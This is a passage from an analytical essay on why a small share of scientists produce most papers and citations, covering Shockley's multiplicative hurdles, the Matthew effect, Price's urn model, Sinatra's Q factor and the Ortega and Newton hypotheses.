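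Price had a better rule in the same book. Urbizagástegui Alvarado quotes him as writing that the most prolific 10 per cent of authors produce about half of the world's scientific literature. That is close to the share who wrote half of the papers among Lotka's chemists (9 per cent) and in a study of botany (11.5 per cent). In sports psychology the top 10 per cent wrote about 44 per cent of the papers. The rule is less accurate for works about Lotka's law, where the top 10 per cent wrote about 35 per cent and about 20 per cent of authors wrote half. The exponent for artificial intelligence implies a similar figure. Still, a share of roughly a tenth to a quarter of authors fits all these literatures without any adjustment for their size. Price's two rules agree in a field of exactly 100 authors, the size he used in his original example.

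## Why do a few scientists publish so much more than the rest?

Price's rule that a tenth of scientists write half of the papers also holds in data from 11 European countries, according to *Success in Science* (2026). This inequality has four main explanations. Prolific scientists may be better at several of the things research requires, or early success may have made later success easier for them. They may hold posts that come with money, students and a place on other people's papers. Luck also matters, especially in how many citations each paper gets. All four can operate at once, but a copy of a prolific scientist would share only the advantages that belong to the scientist rather than to the scientist's situation.

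### Abilities that multiply

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) counted the papers and patents of staff at several laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, and the counts followed a lognormal distribution.

Shockley suggested that a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper, and he listed eight:

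1. Think of a good problem.
2. Work on it.
3. Recognise a worthwhile result.
4. Decide when to stop and write up.
5. Write adequately.
6. Learn from criticism.
7. Submit the paper to a journal.
8. Persist with any changes the journal wants.

He then supposed that a person's output is proportional to the product of eight scores, one for each hurdle. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at every hurdle publishes about 26 times as much as the average person (1.5^8). If the scores were added instead, the same person would publish only 50 per cent more. A fifty-fold gap requires an advantage of 63 per cent at each hurdle, which is easier to believe than a fifty-fold advantage at any one of them.

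Multiplication also explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Very productive people are rare in this model because they have to be good at all eight abilities. If the abilities are independent, only one person in 256 is above the median in all of them.

Someone who is average at seven hurdles and has a tenth of the average score on the eighth publishes a tenth as much as the average person. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* points out that the last two hurdles are largely about coping with rejection, which few academics think of as a research skill. Some readers replied that co-authors can make up for each other's weaknesses, so a poor writer can team up with a good one. One reader expected this to make output even more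 skewed, because good collaborators could compensate for their other weaknesses.

Shockley also concluded that a manager who wants the most papers for the money should hire the very best researchers, even at much higher pay. The best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 per cent more than the average one while producing ten times as much.

The lognormal shape is weak evidence for these particular hurdles, since multiplying many other sets of factors would produce it too. The factors don't have to be abilities. Another reader of the post noted that working on a problem takes funding and suitable experiments, and even a very able scientist who has neither may score zero on the second hurdle.

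### The Matthew effect

The best-known account of cumulative advantage in science is *The Matthew Effect in Science*, by the sociologist Merton (1968). He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. They noticed this mostly when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together, or when both made the same discovery independently. One physicist said that when he was unknown, famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out, and that now that he was famous, he suspected he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

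Well-known scientists tend to get more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. Recognition also brings better facilities, which help a scientist do further work. Prizes exaggerate differences in merit. The French Academy has only 40 seats, and Descartes, Molière and Proust never held one. Merton used "the 41st chair" to describe the position of people who are as good as the winners of a prize but never receive it.

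Merton thought the laureates were credible because the injustice they described benefited them. But their memories don't show how large the effect is, or whether it can account for a gap of fifty to one.

### Identical authors with unequal records

In his 1976 article, Price used an urn to show how large the effects of cumulative advantage can be. In a version for authors, each author starts with one paper and an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball, then draws balls one at a time. Whenever the ball is red, the author publishes another paper and returns the ball to the urn with an extra red one. After drawing a black ball, the author never publishes again.

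The chance of a second paper is 1/2. An author who gets it has two red balls and one black, so the chance of a third paper is 2/3, and after that it is 3/4. With 600 authors, the expected numbers are:

| Papers so far | Authors who get this far | Chance of another paper | Authors who stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1/2 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 2/3 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 3/4 | 50 |
| 4 | 150 | 4/5 | 30 |
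| 5 | 120 | 5/6 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 10/11 | 5 |

Six of the 600 scientists reach 100 papers, while 300 never publish a second. All of them started with the same urn, so their output differs only because of luck in the early draws. The number who stop at exactly k papers is 600/(k(k+1)). For large k this is almost the same as 600/k², so the urn produces Lotka's inverse-square law.

Price's rule is milder than the verse from Matthew, in which those who have little lose even that. To match the verse, each black ball drawn would have to go back with an extra black one, making another failure more likely. Price left this out because he thought of not publishing as a non-event that didn't affect a scientist's later chances.

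The urn shows that cumulative advantage could produce the skew without any differences in ability, but differences in ability alone could produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose each author has a fixed chance p of going on to another paper, whatever their past success, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across authors. An author with chance p writes at least n more papers with probability p^n, and the average of p^n over all values of p is 1/(n+1). So half of the authors write at least one more paper, a third at least two more and a quarter at least three more, as in the table.

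This explanation also reproduces the rising chance of another paper. Authors with ten papers are very likely to write an eleventh, because nearly everyone with a low p has stopped publishing by then. A count of papers per author therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations, however many authors it covers. Distinguishing them requires evidence on how careers develop, or on what happens when a scientist's standing changes but the work doesn't.

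### Do scientists grow further apart as they age?

Allison and Stewart proposed a test in 1974 that uses scientists' ages. If one scientist always writes one paper a year and another always writes four, the second has four times as many papers after five years and after 25. Under cumulative advantage the ratio should grow, because the scientist who is ahead publishes faster and faster. Inequality among scientists of the same age should therefore increase as they get older.

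According to *Top performers and top journals* (2026), Allison and Stewart found that cumulative advantage explains part of the differences in productivity. It does not explain the differences among the youngest scientists, who have had little time to accumulate advantages. The alternative, which sociologists call the "sacred spark" hypothesis, is that some scientists are exceptional from the start. Differences among beginners do not prove this hypothesis, because an early lead could also come from a good supervisor or a well-equipped laboratory.

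*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) applied the same test to researchers grouped by years since their doctorate. The sign of cumulative advantage was much stronger in paper counts than in co-author counts. This fits the view that productive scientists attract collaborators, and it counts against the view that gaining collaborators makes scientists productive.

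The groups contained different people at different ages, so the comparison did not follow anyone through a career. Researchers who finished their doctorates decades apart also began their careers under different conditions. Even in a group followed for life, inequality could widen because some people's skills improve faster than others'. The same problem affects a study by Petersen and colleagues, who looked at the time between an author's successive papers in the same leading journal and concluded that the Matthew effect was present. Shorter waits later in a career would fit both cumulative advantage and a scientist getting better with practice.

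### Laboratories, money and co-authors

Some scientists publish more partly because of the post they hold. Suppose a laboratory has ten junior researchers who each write two papers a year, and its head is a co-author on all of them. The head gets 20 papers a year before starting any work of their own. If a successor would get the same 20, those papers are due to the post. Even if the juniors publish so much because of the head's ideas and supervision, the papers are only partly due to the head's ability, since a less able head with the same budget would still get some of them.

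Funding can have a lasting effect on a career. A review on the blog Nintil describes a study of young scientists in the Netherlands by Bol and colleagues (2018). Eight years after they applied for an early-career grant, the winners had received three times as much funding as the losers and were twice as likely to be full professors. Between 10 and 26 per cent of the effect arose because losers were less likely to apply for other funding afterwards.

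The study compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who should have been about equally good. Nintil objects that the two groups were almost a standard deviation apart in papers and citations, although the gap in citations was narrower among the people closest to the cut-off. The Dutch figures are good evidence that early success brings funding and professorships, but they don't show how many extra papers those resources produce.

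Papers of similar quality can also receive different recognition depending on where they were published and whether the author is a man or a woman. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) cites a finding that papers in a journal that no longer exists received 20 per cent fewer citations than comparable papers in active journals. It also lists studies of neuroscience, political science, astronomy and physics in which women received fewer citations than men for similar work. These differences are much too small to explain a fifty-fold gap by themselves, but a scientist who is at a slight disadvantage with every paper may also find it harder to get the next grant.

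### Luck and the best paper of a career

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. Their sample included 2,887 physicists, according to *Evolution of impact and productivity* (2017), a notice from EASE, an association of science editors. The researchers measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years, then looked for the most cited paper in each career.

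A scientist's best paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers. For someone with 40 papers, the first and the last each have a one in 40 chance of being the best. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their best paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they publish more papers in those years. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the impacts of the papers within each career but kept the publication dates the same, they got the same pattern.

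This is also evidence about cumulative advantage. If a great success made readers more likely to cite the scientist's later work, papers published after the best one should have more impact than those published before it. Sinatra and colleagues found no such difference, though they allowed that another measure of impact might reveal one. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) puts more emphasis on changes within a career and reports periods of unusually high impact.

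Luck alone does not explain the data. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every scientist's papers draw their impact from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they publish. The model wrongly predicted how the impact of a scientist's best paper varies with their number of papers. It also could not explain why scientists with one extremely successful paper tend to have highly cited papers in general.

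They therefore gave each scientist a fixed personal factor, Q. The impact of a paper is Q × p, where p is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist with a Q of 6 gets three times as many citations as one with a Q of 2 for an equally lucky paper. The estimates use natural logarithms, and the last column below converts each variance into the effect of being one standard deviation above average:

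| Quantity | Variance of its logarithm | One standard deviation multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| Luck of a single paper, p | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| Personal factor, Q | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Number of papers, N | 0.33 | 1.8 |

For a single paper, luck accounts for 0.93 of a total variance of 1.14, or 82 per cent, and Q for the other 18 per cent. But luck averages out over a career. The typical scientist in the sample had about 28 papers, and averaging over that many reduces the variance due to luck to 0.03. In this model, Q then accounts for about 86 per cent of the variance between scientists in average impact (measured in logarithms). A long record is therefore a much better guide to a scientist's Q than one successful paper.

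The model takes the number of papers as given, so it does not explain why some people write so many. It does suggest that being prolific and being highly cited are mostly separate. The correlation between the logarithms of Q and N is about 0.34, so Q accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the number of papers. The main sample included only people who had been publishing for at least 20 years, so it leaves out the many authors who stop after one or two papers.

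### What Q measures

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make good use of the available knowledge, but they had no separate measure of ability. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for Q as the average logarithm of the citations to a scientist's papers, minus the average logarithm of luck, which is 0.92, with the result converted back from logarithms. For example, three papers with 10, 20 and 40 citations have a geometric mean of 20. Dividing this by e^0.92, or about 2.5, gives a Q of 8.

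Q therefore rises with anything that raises the citations of all of a person's papers, including talent, a famous university, a well-known co-author or a crowded field in which more people write papers that could cite the work. Sinatra and colleagues report that Q stays the same throughout a career and helps to predict Nobel prizes. A constant Q could reflect ability, but it could also reflect a lasting advantage of position, since a scientist who starts at a leading university often stays at one.

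*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that the data may not require a personal factor. In an older model, a scientist who writes a paper picks a few earlier papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. Papers that already have citations then collect more, whatever their quality. The original model contradicts the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but the article claims that an upgraded version can reproduce them. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the Q model also gave consistent results for creative careers outside science. This makes the pattern more general but doesn't settle what Q is, because artists also have reputations that could affect their success.

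### How awards change the reception of earlier work

An award can suddenly raise a scientist's status without changing the papers they have already published. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used this in *Matthew* to measure the effect of status separately from the quality of the work. They studied scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research funder whose appointments bring money and prestige.

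Azoulay and colleagues paired each paper that a winner had published before the appointment with a very similar paper by a close contender. The two papers had been gaining citations at nearly the same rate. If the winner's paper then gained them faster, the likely reason was the winner's new status.

The winners' papers gained a small, temporary lead in citations. Nintil puts the average gain at about one citation. Papers from the year before the award gained about three citations at first and about one after ten years, while papers at least two years old at the time gained nothing. The effect was larger when readers had more reason to be unsure of a paper's quality, as with work in new areas or by scientists who were not yet well known. It was almost twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, according to The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*.

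Azoulay and colleagues also ran a cruder comparison that accounted for the scientist's quality but not the quality of each paper, and the apparent effect of status was much larger. Studies that compare famous and obscure scientists without matching their papers are therefore likely to exaggerate the Matthew effect.

The result has a narrow scope. The winners were already successful, so their status had less room to rise than a beginner's. Azoulay and colleagues also looked only at earlier papers, deliberately leaving out anything the winners achieved with the money. They mention a study by Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) that found a clear effect of status on attention. Authors' names on proposals for internet standards were sometimes replaced by "et al.", more or less at random, and hiding a prominent name reduced downloads more than hiding an obscure one.

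The evidence from Nobel prizes agrees with that from the HHMI appointments. Nintil cites a count of citations from 1961 in which physicists about to win the prize averaged 62, recent winners 42 and other scientists 5.5. The future winners were far ahead before the prize could have helped them. Li and colleagues (2020) found that laureates' citations per paper fell by about 11 per cent after the prize and later recovered. The laureates had begun to publish in new fields, which may explain the fall, but a strong status effect should have raised the figure.

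There is also evidence that the work itself differs in quality. Li and Agha compared projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health whose applicants had similar records and institutions. Projects that reviewers scored one standard deviation worse led to 7.3 per cent fewer publications and 14.8 per cent fewer citations. The differences are modest, but reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals beyond the applicants' prestige.

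### How much of the gap is personal?

There is strong evidence of lasting differences between scientists. These differences are already visible among beginners, and the citation records of long careers differ by more than luck would produce if everyone were equally good. The HHMI results also make it unlikely that fame alone explains why established scientists get so many citations. Nobody has yet shown how much of the lasting difference comes from ability and how much from training, contacts or a good laboratory.

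The effect of ability is harder to isolate in the number of papers a scientist publishes than in their impact. The award studies and the Q model are about citations, and a prolific scientist's paper count usually includes work that students and colleagues did. The tests based on age suggest that the gap in output grows during a career. If so, a count taken near the end overstates how much scientists differed at the start.

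The causes may also multiply one another, as Shockley's hurdles do. If one scientist is five times as able as another (meaning they would publish five times as much with the same resources) and works in a laboratory that makes anyone ten times as productive, the gap in output will be fifty-fold. A tenfold difference in ability and a fivefold difference in resources would produce the same gap. Shockley's figure of fifty fits either case, so we can't use it to estimate how much more able the best scientists are.

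## Does important work come from the same small group?

Price guessed in 1965 that the most prolific authors, who write half of a country's papers, also produce 70 to 80 per cent of its important work. At 75 per cent, each of their papers would be three times as likely to be important as a paper by another author. If their papers were no better than average, they would produce only half of the important work, and the many authors who publish less would produce the rest.

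### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied the careers of outstanding creators for two decades and proposed the equal-odds rule. Under this rule, a person's number of successful ideas is proportional to the number of ideas they produce, as *Not Quite Equal Odds* explains. Suppose a "hit" is a paper among the most cited 1 per cent, and every paper has the same 1 per cent chance of becoming one:

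| Papers in a career | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |

Prolific scientists would then each have a larger number of famous papers simply because they tried more often. *Does Quantity Make a Difference?* (2015) calls the number of tries the decisive variable. The rule also means that scientists with many hits have many misses. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026), Frahm and Shepelyansky found that, on average across 15 Nobel laureates, the most cited 10 per cent of a laureate's articles received 71 per cent of the citations, while the least cited half received 2.7 per cent. Einstein's five most cited articles, out of 498, account for 40 per cent of his citations. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it leaves out uncited articles.

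Publishing more papers raises the expected number of citations to an author's best one, just as rolling a die more times raises the expected highest roll. To test whether this effect alone explained the relationship between quantity and quality, *And, not or* shuffled each author's citation counts at random among that author's papers. The relationship was nearly the same in the shuffled records as in the real ones.

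That test compares papers within one career, but the strict rule fails when scientists are compared with one another. In *How Many Is Too Many?*, Larivière and Costas (2016) studied researchers who published their first paper between 1981 and 1985, and found that the proportion of their papers in the top 1 per cent rose with the number they published. The link was strongest in medicine and the life sciences and weakest in the humanities, law and some social sciences. Prolific authors therefore have more than their proportional share of hits, as Price expected. But cumulative advantage could produce the same pattern, if an early hit leads to more papers.

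Citations are also distributed more unequally than papers. *Inequality and cumulative advantage in science careers* (2014) measured both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. Among researchers publishing in high-impact journals, it averaged 0.48 for papers and 0.73 for citations. This doesn't show that prolific authors write better papers, because luck in how often each paper is cited would add to the inequality even if every paper had equal odds of being highly cited.

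### Ortega, Newton and Ecclesiastes

A scientist with few hits can still matter if other people's hits depend on their work. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", in the translation that The Spectator (1972) printed. The Ortega hypothesis, named after him, holds that science advances through many modest contributions, without which the great discoveries would be impossible.

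The Newton hypothesis holds that top work builds mainly on earlier top work. Its name comes from Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Turner and Chubin (1976), in *Another Appraisal of Ortega, the Coles, and Science Policy*, added the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, on which luck largely decides which scientists become prominent. (In the Book of Ecclesiastes, the race is not to the swift, because time and chance happen to everyone.)

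Shrinking a field would have different effects under the three hypotheses. If Ortega was right, cutting the number of ordinary scientists would slow down the best ones. Under the Newton hypothesis, many scientists could leave with little loss. If prominence is mostly luck, nobody can say in advance who should leave, and a smaller field has fewer chances of a lucky success.

### Whose work did the best physics papers cite?

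Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up the authors in its reference list. Nintil gives the results, from which the last column below follows:

| Group of cited authors | Size of the group | Share of citations | Citations per head, compared with everyone outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top nine departments | 21% | 60% | 6 times |
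| With more than 60 citations | 8% | 43% | 9 times |
| With at least one award | 26% | 70% | 7 times |

The evidence in the second row is partly circular, because a group chosen for having many citations is bound to receive many. Departments and awards are better evidence, although both may bring scientists attention as well as reflect good work.

The Coles also examined the references in a larger set of papers from *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal. Even rarely cited papers relied mostly on work by a small group of eminent physicists. This contradicts the idea that ordinary scientists build on one another's work and the best scientists then build on that work.

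But the same table shows that 40 per cent of the citations in the best papers went to physicists outside the top nine departments, and 30 per cent went to physicists without an award. A physicist outside these groups was much less likely to contribute to a leading physicist's work, but there were so many of them that their combined contribution was large.

### Could physics have shrunk?

The Coles then asked whether physics could advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. Most articles seemed to have little influence. Of the articles *Physical Review* published in 1963, 80 per cent had four or fewer citations in the 1966 citation index, and 47 per cent had one or none. The Coles tentatively suggested that universities could train fewer physicists and give more resources to each. In Nintil's account, this meant halving the number of new doctorates.

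They considered the objection that leading physicists still used some work by ordinary ones. They replied that ordinary scientists have many "functional equivalents", meaning other people who could have done the same work. It would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann, who won a Nobel prize for his work on elementary particles, but much easier to replace someone he cited once. They said the same about laboratory technicians, whose work is often vital but rarely appears in a reference list.

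Suppose three leading physicists use the work of 30 out of 100 other scientists. If the 100 are interchangeable, the field can lose any 70 of them, because the remaining 30 could do the same work. If each has a different speciality, a random cut of 70 removes, on average, 21 of the 30 whose work the leaders used. The Coles' argument therefore holds only if ordinary scientists are interchangeable or someone can tell beforehand whose work will be useful. There must also be more ordinary scientists than the leaders need, even if any of them could do the work.

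Another objection was that ordinary scientists train the next generation. The Coles answered that eminent scientists mostly train one another. Their evidence was that nine universities had awarded the doctorates of 69 per cent of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences and 80 per cent of American Nobel laureates. But a fifth of the laureates had earned their doctorates elsewhere, and a doctorate from a famous university doesn't show who taught its holder before that.

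The Coles thought departments could recognise the most promising applicants, so fewer places need not mean fewer outstanding physicists. They were less sure who would apply, because a shrinking field might put off very able students, and physics would then lose some of its future leaders along with the borderline candidates. Stephen Cole later studied newly hired physicists and then withdrew the suggestion that physics could shrink without slowing its progress.

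Among Lotka's chemists, the 93 per cent with nine papers or fewer wrote 54 per cent of the papers. If the equal-odds rule holds, they also wrote 54 per cent of the important ones. Their true share is probably lower, since a higher proportion of prolific authors' papers tends to be important, but a field that dismissed everyone with a short publication list could still lose a lot of important work.

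### Influence without a citation

The Coles' figures measure influence only if scientists cite the work that influenced them. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued in 1986 that reference lists omit much of that work. If a paper builds on ten earlier ones and cites them all, a later author who relies on the same ten may cite only that paper, which then gets all the credit. Einstein's early work drew on Mach and Planck, according to Nintil, but had no formal citations.

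The Coles replied to the MacRobertses in 1987. Nintil thinks that restoring missing citations would make the distribution even more unequal. For example, thousands of biologists use the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it. Adding those citations would increase the lead of an already famous paper. The objection about missing citations could support the Ortega hypothesis only if the uncited influences were important, more evenly spread than the cited ones, and the work of people who were hard to replace.

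Some evidence suggests that citations to less prominent researchers are missing more often. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared the abstracts of nearly 20 million papers to find countries that did very similar research but cited each other less than that similarity suggested. Countries at the centre of a field increasingly received more citations than others doing similar research. However, similar abstracts don't prove that one group influenced the other, as both may have learned from a third.

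Citations can also exaggerate the influence of well-known work, because some authors cite papers they haven't read. Hoerman and Nowicke's *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (1995) found evidence of this in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis, where mistakes in references passed from one article to the next.

### Prominence by chance

Turner and Chubin offered another explanation of the Coles' results. Scientists might differ only slightly in talent, with a few becoming prominent through luck and then receiving more recognition because they are already prominent (the Matthew effect). The best papers would then cite a small group of scientists even if many people outside that group were nearly as good.

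The award studies weaken this explanation, since a sudden rise in status brought only a few extra citations to earlier papers. Sinatra and colleagues also found lasting differences over long careers, which a single stroke of luck is unlikely to explain. But the differences need not come from talent. Albert-László Barabási, the senior author of that study, told an interviewer "I don't understand where this quality factor comes from", as Davis (2016) reports.

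### A larger test with papers from 2003

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested the three hypotheses on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. They sorted these papers into six classes by the citations each received in the following five years, with the most cited 1 per cent as the top class. They then sorted the papers in the reference lists into the same classes.

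It is more informative to compare the reference lists of different classes of paper than to count citations to highly cited papers, since finding that scientists cite those often proves little. Under the Newton hypothesis, top papers should cite earlier top papers more often than medium papers do. Bornmann and colleagues took the Ortega hypothesis to predict that both classes would cite medium papers equally often, and the Ecclesiastes hypothesis to predict no systematic relationship.

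In all four broad fields, top papers cited top papers more often, and medium papers cited medium papers more often. Nintil reads the graph as showing that over half of the references in top life sciences papers were to other top papers. The differences were also large in the health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences.

| Field | Papers from 2003 | Share of all references that went to top papers | Share of references the database covered |
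|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | Over 20% | 43% |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | Over 20% | 31% |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | Under 20% | 31% |
| Social sciences | 41,095 | Under 10% | 3% |

The result for the social sciences is very uncertain because the database missed 97 per cent of the references, as the last column shows. Bornmann and colleagues also suggested that social scientists belong to many separate schools of thought and share fewer landmark works to cite.

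To check whether authors were just citing papers that were already famous, they kept only references to papers from 2002, because authors in 2003 couldn't yet know how often those papers would be cited. The results hardly changed. This is good evidence that authors don't pick papers by their citation counts, but it doesn't fully answer Turner and Chubin, because an author can recognise a famous name on a new paper.

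The popularity of a topic could also produce the pattern. If a subject suddenly attracts thousands of researchers, its papers receive many citations and mostly cite one another. *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme example, in which 98 of the 100 most cited papers published in 2020 and 2021 were related to COVID-19. A top paper on COVID-19 would have cited other top papers even if its authors were of average ability. Self-citation is a further problem. Bornmann and colleagues could not remove it because they had no reliable way to tell which papers shared an author. Their database had 8,173 documents from 2009 by authors called Singh.

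The study supports a moderate version of the Newton hypothesis, in which important papers rely more on earlier important papers than other papers do. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledged that top papers also cited a notable amount of medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the discoveries would have happened without it. They still thought their findings might justify giving leading scientists a larger share of research funding, especially in the life and health sciences. Because they compared papers rather than people, they could not tell whether the same scientists kept writing the top papers.

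### The most cited 1 per cent of authors

Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, followed about 4 million authors and 26 million papers in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. Between 2000 and 2015, the share of citations going to the most cited 1 per cent of authors rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

Citations to papers show the opposite trend. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) found in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* that between 1980 and 2020 the most cited 1 per cent of papers kept a steady share of about 10 per cent of citations. The share of the top 10 per cent fell from 50 to 44 per cent, counting citations in the first two years after publication, and the Gini coefficient also fell.

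Earlier researchers had disagreed about this trend. James Evans argued in 2008 that online journals were narrowing the range of papers that scientists cite. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault found in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) that citations had been spreading out since about 1990. Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count papers that nobody cites. Suppose five papers have ten citations each and five have none, and then each uncited paper gets one citation. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, falls from 0.50 to 0.41 across all ten papers. A researcher who leaves out uncited papers would see it rise from 0 to 0.41, because the five newly cited papers enter the data.

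Kozlowski and colleagues report that the proportion of papers with no citations after ten years, excluding self-citations, fell from 34 per cent for those published in 1980 to 11 per cent for those published in 2010. They attribute much of the decline to the growing number of papers from Europe and Asia, which cite a lot of little-known work.

Citations can spread out across papers while a few authors gain a larger share of them, because one author can appear on many papers. Suppose a professor writes ten papers, each with a different co-author, and each paper gets ten citations. The papers are equally cited, but if every author gets full credit, the professor has 100 citations and each co-author has ten.

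Physics and astronomy are the extreme case of long author lists. Schmidt, Fecher and Kobsda (2017), in *Et alia mille*, found that articles by the 20 highest-performing authors in the subject averaged 1,268 authors and 27 citations. An article with those numbers adds about 34,000 citations to its authors' combined records under full credit, but 27 under fractional credit. Nielsen and Andersen found that a steep rise in the top authors' share of citations since 2011 was specific to this field. In the other fields, the top 1 per cent's share still rose from 14.7 to 19.6 per cent with fractional credit, so long author lists do not explain the whole increase.

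The top 1 per cent's share rose from 14.7 to 19.6 per cent. Their output per person did not rise under fractional credit, and neither did their citations per paper, according to the summary in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023). Their share could still have grown if everyone else's average had fallen. If the top group's average was unchanged, the average for other authors would have had to fall by about 30 per cent.

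Such a fall is plausible. Nielsen and Andersen did not test the causes, but the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'* lists some possibilities. More researchers now have short careers in fixed-term posts, or play secondary roles in large projects. Funders may also be giving more of their money to scientists who are already highly cited.

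More recent figures show that the inequality persists, but they don't extend the trend. A study of 8.2 million authors with papers from 1996 to 2021, reported in Cosmos, found that a small "top class" produced a disproportionate share of the output. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that 10 per cent of the scientists at universities such as Princeton and Cambridge have about 65 per cent of the citations there. They counted only scientists with at least 500 citations and subtracted 500 from each total, which lowered Princeton's Gini coefficient from 0.885 to 0.802.

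None of these figures can show whether the number of eminent scientists keeps pace with a growing field. The most cited 1 per cent is 100 people in a field of 10,000 authors and 400 in a field of 40,000, regardless of how good the additional 300 are.

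## Does the number of eminent scientists grow only as the square root of a field?

The evidence for square-root growth is mixed. Among American physicists in the 1960s and 1970s, the number with cited work kept pace with the number hired. In nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, the number of first-rate contributors grew roughly as the square root of the field's size at first and more slowly later. The two studies used very different standards of eminence, and some standards determine the rate of growth by definition.

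### Price's reasoning

In *Little Science, Big Science*, Price began with Francis Galton, a Victorian statistician who had tried to estimate the number of eminent men of science in Britain. Price then turned to Lotka's inverse-square law and defined a scientist's "solidness" as the logarithm of the number of papers they publish in a lifetime. On this scale, going from 1 paper to 10 is the same step as going from 10 to 100. Under Lotka's law, each such step leaves about a tenth as many authors.

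The elite grows as the square root of the field if it consists of everyone in the upper half of the solidness scale. Suppose the top author in a field of 100 has 100 papers. Halfway up the scale is 10 papers, and about six authors reach it. In a field of 10,000 whose top author has 10,000 papers, halfway is 100 papers, and about 60 authors reach it. The elite grows tenfold while the field grows a hundredfold, but this happens only because the cut-off rises from 10 papers to 100.

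The doubling times given in The New York Review of Books fit a square root only if science doubles every 10 years, the fastest rate in the range, and the number of very good scientists doubles every 20. If science doubles every 15 years instead, the number of very good scientists grows as the total to the power of 3/4. Over 60 years, the number of very good scientists would grow eightfold, while science as a whole would grow 64-fold with a 10-year doubling time or 16-fold with a 15-year one.

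Price suggested a much slower rate in 1965, conjecturing that the logarithm of the number of authors measures the extent of a field's "hard core" literature. He had in mind the Weber-Fechner law in psychology, under which a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. He thought that going from the first paper to the second was about as difficult for an author as going from the 100th to the 200th. The same article contains Price's law on papers, which uses the square root. When a field grows from 10,000 authors to 1,000,000, the square root rises tenfold and the logarithm rises by half, so the two can't both describe the growth of the same elite.

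### Rousseau's law

Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, took the idea much further in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). He called the square-root rule Rousseau's law, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau. *Rousseau's law*, Jonathan Furner's 2002 message to a mailing list on the measurement of science, quotes two versions. In 1978 Rescher wrote that the volume of really important production is the square root of total production. In 1993 he wrote that a population of n people has √n members of high visibility. One version can be true without the other, because the first is about results, the second is about people, and one person can produce several important results.

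Furner asked whether Rousseau had ever proposed such a law. George Zipf, who studied similar patterns in language, had remarked in 1949 that the statement "seems to evade specific reference", and Price's book does not mention Rousseau. The information scientist Ronald Rousseau (2002), in a reply also titled *Rousseau's law*, traced it to Book III, chapter 1 of *The Social Contract*. There the philosopher uses the square root of a state's population as an example of how large its government should be, so a state of 10,000 people would have a government of 100. This suggestion about the size of governments provides no evidence about how many people become eminent.

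### Rescher's ladder of quality

Rescher also proposed that the number of results grows more slowly at higher levels of quality. On this view, if a field has produced Q results in total, the number that reach a given level is Q raised to some power between 0 and 1. The power falls as the level becomes more demanding, for example from 3/4 to 1/2 to 1/4. A power of 1/2 gives Rousseau's law. *Quality Retardation*, a chapter of a later book (Rescher 2006), describes higher-quality elites as "not just increasingly exclusive but slower growing as well".

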